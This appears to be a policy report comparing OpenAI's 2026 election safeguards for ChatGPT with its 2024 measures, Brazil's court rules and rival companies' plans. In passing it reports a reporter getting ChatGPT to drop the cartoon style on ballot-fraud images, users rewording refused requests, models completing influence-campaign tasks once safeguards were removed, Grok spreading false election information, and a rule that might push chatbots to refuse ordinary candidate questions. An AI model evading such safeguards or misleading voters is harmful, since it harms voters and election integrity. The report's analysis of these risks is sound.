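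Eko, a campaign group, tested four chatbots between 24 June and 1 July. Its researchers posed as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter and asked 25 questions about the election. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reported that 12% of ChatGPT's answers were partly or wholly wrong, compared with 12% for Grok, 8% for Gemini and 24% for Meta AI. Some of the chatbots' answers changed with the voter's politics or suggested candidates, but the report does not make clear whether ChatGPT's did.

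By October, chatbots were avoiding voting recommendations, according to a study by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university. But when an answer named both President Lula and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula came first 98.7% of the time (Caparroz 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*). The chatbots may have put the sitting president first or followed the polls; alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first. Caparroz cautions that the order is not a sign of political preference. The figure covers several chatbots, so ChatGPT's rate could be different.

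ITS Rio and Eko ran their tests before OpenAI filed its plan, so the results can't show whether the plan worked. Federal prosecutors have ITS Rio's study in a case file, but it is unclear whether they acted on it. A news search found no court order against ChatGPT during the campaign. This is weak evidence that no order was issued, because regional judges issue many orders that the press never reports.

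### Binding rules and lawful speech

Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the March rules, wrote that the chatbot rule was meant to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' choices. He defended the 72-hour ban as a way to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment. This is a good argument for acting quickly, since a candidate has almost no time to rebut a fake that appears on the last weekend.

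Binding rules also apply to companies that would not act voluntarily. X Brasil (2026), for example, had to file a plan covering Grok. The rules also led OpenAI to tell Brazil's court, and therefore the public, more about its safeguards than it had told American voters.

The main worry is that companies will remove lawful posts to be safe, because a platform can become liable for leaving a banned fake online but faces much less risk for deleting a legitimate joke. Before the vote on the rules, IRIS (2026), a Brazilian internet research institute, urged the court to protect due process in moderation and to balance companies' duties.

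The court did require platforms that remove material on their own initiative, such as false claims about voting machines, to tell users why and let them appeal. Users can also ask a judge to restore the post. Artigo 19 (2026), a free-expression group, counted these due-process duties among the improvements in the new rules, along with the chatbot rule and the compliance plans, though it had reservations on other points. But an appeal helps little in the last 72 hours before the vote, because a post restored afterward can't reach people before they vote.

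The 72-hour ban is the hardest rule to defend. Read literally, it covers a clearly labelled AI parody of a candidate, which deceives nobody, and a harmless AI-edited clip that the candidate posts herself. Critics could also object that the court restricted a right by instruction, which the elections law does not allow. A narrower ban on deceptive content would stop the fake withdrawal video just as well.

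The chatbot rule has a similar problem. A cautious company might refuse even to say which candidates support a particular policy, because the answer could count as "suggesting" candidates. Banning chatbots only from naming a preferred candidate would avoid that.

### Voters in other countries

OpenAI offered much less to voters outside the United States and Brazil. It named no local source of voting rules and no supplier of vote counts for other countries, so a Swede who asked ChatGPT where to vote in September's general election had to rely on whatever web search found. OpenAI promised in May to keep improving how web search finds helpful information and links to sources. Its rules on misuse, ban on political advertisements and image marks are not limited to the two countries.

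## Comparison with OpenAI's 2024 policies and with other companies' 2026 plans

OpenAI ran a smaller election programme in 2024. OpenAI announced it that January and reported results on 8 November, three days after the US presidential election. It had these main parts:

- When people asked where or how to vote in the United States, ChatGPT sent them to CanIVote.org, a site from the National Association of Secretaries of State. About 1 million responses did this in the month before the vote.
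- When people asked for results, ChatGPT told them to check news sources such as AP and Reuters. About 2 million responses included this message on election day and the day after.
- ChatGPT refused to make images of real people. In the month before the vote it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz.
- Developers could not use OpenAI's models to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, or chatbots that posed as candidates or local governments.
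- OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to images from its DALL·E 3 generator. It also gave researchers early access to a classifier, a program that estimates whether DALL·E 3 made a picture.

### What the 2024 figures measure

These figures measure what ChatGPT did and don't show whether voters were better informed. A million responses could have gone to far fewer than a million people, and OpenAI did not report how many of them opened the link. It also did not report how many questions about voting ChatGPT received, so the share of answers that included the link is unknown. That share would be about 90% if there were 1.1 million questions and 25% if there were 4 million.

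The number of refusals is even harder to interpret. It could be high because the safeguard worked well or because many people tried to get around it, and one person who reworded a request ten times could account for ten refusals. OpenAI did not estimate how many such images ChatGPT made anyway.

Outsiders could not check any of this. In February 2024, OpenAI and 26 other companies signed an accord with eight commitments on deceptive AI election content. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) found that the accord had no agreed measures of progress and no independent audits. OpenAI was more forthcoming than most signatories. It answered all three requests for information that the paper covered, while fewer than half of the companies sent a progress report for the accord's website.

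No comparable counts from OpenAI for 2026 are publicly known, so the two years can be compared only by the company's promises and the results of outside tests.

### What changed by 2026

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How and where to vote | Link to CanIVote.org | Democracy Works data in ChatGPT, with official links |
| Results | Message to check news sources | AP vote counts in ChatGPT |
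| Marks on images | C2PA | C2PA and SynthID |
| Checking an image | Classifier for some researchers | Public tool that reads both marks |
| Pictures of politicians | Refused | No general ban |
| Scenes of election interference | No separate rule announced | Drawn as cartoons |
| Campaigning | No campaign applications | No scaled messaging, but everyday work allowed |
| Political advertisements in ChatGPT | Not mentioned | Banned |
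| Security tools for election systems | Not mentioned | Offered to manufacturers, then also to states |
| Political neutrality | No preferences or recommendations | The same aim, with a published bias test |
| Federal bills endorsed | One | Two |

The largest change is that ChatGPT now tries to answer questions for which it used to refer people to other sources. This helps people who would never have opened a link. But an out-of-date record or a garbled sentence can now send a voter to the wrong place, and someone who already has an answer has less reason to visit the official site.

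The same is true of election results. A live count can mislead users about who is winning if ChatGPT leaves out how many votes remain to be counted, a risk it avoids by only telling them to check AP.

The AI search company Perplexity tried this before OpenAI. It opened an election hub with AP and Democracy Works data in November 2024, but Bernard found that the hub was inactive by June 2026.

Before the 2024 European Parliament election, ChatGPT directed people to the parliament's official voting site. OpenAI announced nothing similar for Europe in its 2026 texts.

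#### Images

Adding a watermark alongside OpenAI's signature means a screenshot no longer removes all evidence of an image's origin. It also makes false alarms more likely, because a watermark detector will occasionally flag a real photo, while a valid OpenAI signature will almost never appear on one by accident.

The 2024 classifier had one possible advantage over the 2026 tool, which finds nothing once both marks are gone. The classifier was designed to recognise DALL·E's images from the pictures themselves, so it might have caught an image after someone had removed the metadata.

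OpenAI has loosened its rules on ChatGPT's images of politicians and made its rules on scenes about voting more specific. In 2024, ChatGPT refused to draw harmless pictures of Harris as well as damaging ones. Satirists and news sites now have more freedom, but so do people who want to smear a candidate.

More users who ask for scenes such as ballot fraud now get a picture they can use. But when ChatGPT draws the scene instead of refusing, a dishonest user only has to get it to drop the cartoon style, as Gizmodo's reporter did. Persistent users can also get past a refusal, but that takes more effort.

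#### Campaigns and cybersecurity

OpenAI said in 2024 that it would keep campaign applications off its platform until it knew more about how well its tools could persuade individuals. Experiments since then have found that chatbots told to persuade can move voters by several points, which strengthens the case for the old ban. The 2026 rule more clearly permits campaign staff to do ordinary work, but they now have to guess how much material counts as "scaled".

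The security offer is new. It could help manufacturers and states find flaws before attackers do, but a list of flaws that they can't fix before the vote would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

### What members of Congress asked for

Two letters from Congress reached AI companies before OpenAI published its May plan. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to 17 technology companies on 16 March, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The week before, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) includes the full letter, which made six requests to companies whose tools create or edit media. OpenAI had met some of them by November:

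| Warner's request | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Attach provenance signals, including prominent visible watermarks | Two invisible marks; a visible one only if the user asks |
| Require companies that resell the tools to do the same | Not mentioned in either election text |
| Share detection methods with platforms, other AI companies and newsrooms | Public checking tool, and an offer to work with social media companies |
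| Set up rapid-response channels for newsrooms and civil society | Newsrooms can apply to check more files; no special election channel announced |
| Give victims of impersonation a way to report it | General reporting form |
| Look for impersonation campaigns and contact the victims | Investigates deceptive use; no promise to contact victims |

The visible watermark is the most important omission because it is the only item on the list that would help voters who see a picture in a feed and never check it. People can crop out the mark, but many who share a picture won't bother.

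Warner also asked social media companies to screen uploads for provenance marks and to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. His letter was about fake media, and he did not ask how accurately chatbots answer questions about voting.

The second letter did raise that subject. On 13 May, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, gave seven AI companies 30 days to explain how they would prevent biased or inaccurate election information, MeriTalk reported. OpenAI released its plan two weeks later. Neither letter was binding, and there is no public evidence that either prompted the plan.

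### How other companies' plans compared by November

When Bernard compared the companies in June, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed election plans for their AI products. Google later published one too, but the other three large companies did not fill most of the gaps he had found.

| Company | Voting information in its AI products | Election results | AI-generated images | Security help for elections |
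|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works | AP | Two marks; cartoons for some scenes | Tools for manufacturers and states |
| Anthropic | Democracy Works | Live results, announced in October | Makes none | No election offer as of June |
| Google | State and local governments, Democracy Works | AP | SynthID; further limits promised | Cyber model and website protection |
| Meta | None announced for Meta AI | None announced | Labels on its social networks | None announced for election offices |
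| Microsoft | No 2026 plan known | No 2026 plan known | No 2026 plan known | No 2026 plan known |
| xAI | No US plan known | No US plan known | No US plan known | No US plan known |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first plan for the midterms resembled what OpenAI had done in 2024. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), people who asked its chatbot Claude about registration or polling places would see a banner linking to TurboVote, the Democracy Works site.

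Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, using more than 200 questions in three wordings each, or over 600 prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Opus therefore answered roughly 50 prompts from its training alone, which is a concern because ISD found that chatbots' answers without citations were much worse.

A separate test of misuse used 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the rates fell to 94% and 90%. The drop suggests that single-request tests overstate how well safeguards work.

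Anthropic also tested whether its models could run an influence campaign on their own. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task, but without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. OpenAI reports no comparable test in its two election texts.

In October, Anthropic announced that it would add Democracy Works data and live results to Claude, in addition to the banners, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). Less than a week later, OpenAI announced that its own integration was live.

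Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about what users asked. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week before the vote. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, which would be about five conversations in a sample of that size.

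Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on election day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, which often have the least coverage for a chatbot to draw on.

These figures also come from the company itself, and they do not show whether Claude's answers were right. They are still more informative than OpenAI's 2024 counts because they are shares of all conversations. Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT.

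#### Google

In June, Google's election page had little information about the company's AI products. By 9 September, Google had a plan much like OpenAI's, described in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026). It was adding polling places, deadlines and live AP results to its Gemini app and the AI features in its search engine. It also offered election officials and other high-risk users free security help, including a model that finds and fixes software flaws and a service that keeps election websites online during attacks.

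Google promised "additional protections" against misleading election images but did not describe them. Gemini performed worse in the Brennan Center's October tests than it had earlier, so there is little sign that the protections worked. According to Ahmed, Gemini also put the mail ballots back into the scene that Runway had altered.

Google has an advantage over OpenAI because it owns platforms where people publish and find media. Candidates can ask YouTube to remove AI-generated videos that use their likeness, but OpenAI cannot control an image once it leaves ChatGPT.

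OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all get voting information from Democracy Works. This probably makes their answers about deadlines more accurate, but a mistake in the Democracy Works data could appear in all three companies' products at once. A voter who checked ChatGPT's answer against Gemini's would then see the same wrong date in both and might trust it more.

The chatbots differed in accuracy even though the companies had similar plans. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covered 151,872 answers from seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and found substantial differences in accuracy between them. Many of the answers probably predate the October integrations.

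#### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Meta's plan focuses on its social networks. Meta (2026) said it would block new political advertisements in the last week of the campaign, require advertisers to disclose some uses of AI, and show Facebook and Instagram users links to official voting information. It announced no safeguards for its chatbot, Meta AI, which is a serious gap because Meta's models did poorly in the ISD and Brennan Center tests.

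Members of Congress were more worried about Meta's decision to end its US fact-checking programme, which had used more than 90 independent organisations. A letter of 17 August from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) said that Meta reportedly still worked with fact-checkers in other countries. In the United States, Meta relies on Community Notes, which users write and rate. It publishes a note only when contributors who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful, which could delay corrections in the last days of a campaign.

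Microsoft made several election commitments before the 2024 vote, including partnerships to show reliable sources in Bing. Bernard found no update for 2026, and no later plan is known.

xAI had no clear election policies in June either. Its chatbot Grok told the Brennan Center's researchers that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities", though a chatbot's description of its own rules is not always reliable. In 2024, Grok had repeated false election information for 10 days before xAI corrected it, according to five secretaries of state who complained. Grok then began linking to an official voting site, but Fortune (2024) noted that this did not address its fake images of candidates.

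The lack of a US plan for Grok was a choice, since X had to file one covering the chatbot in Brazil.
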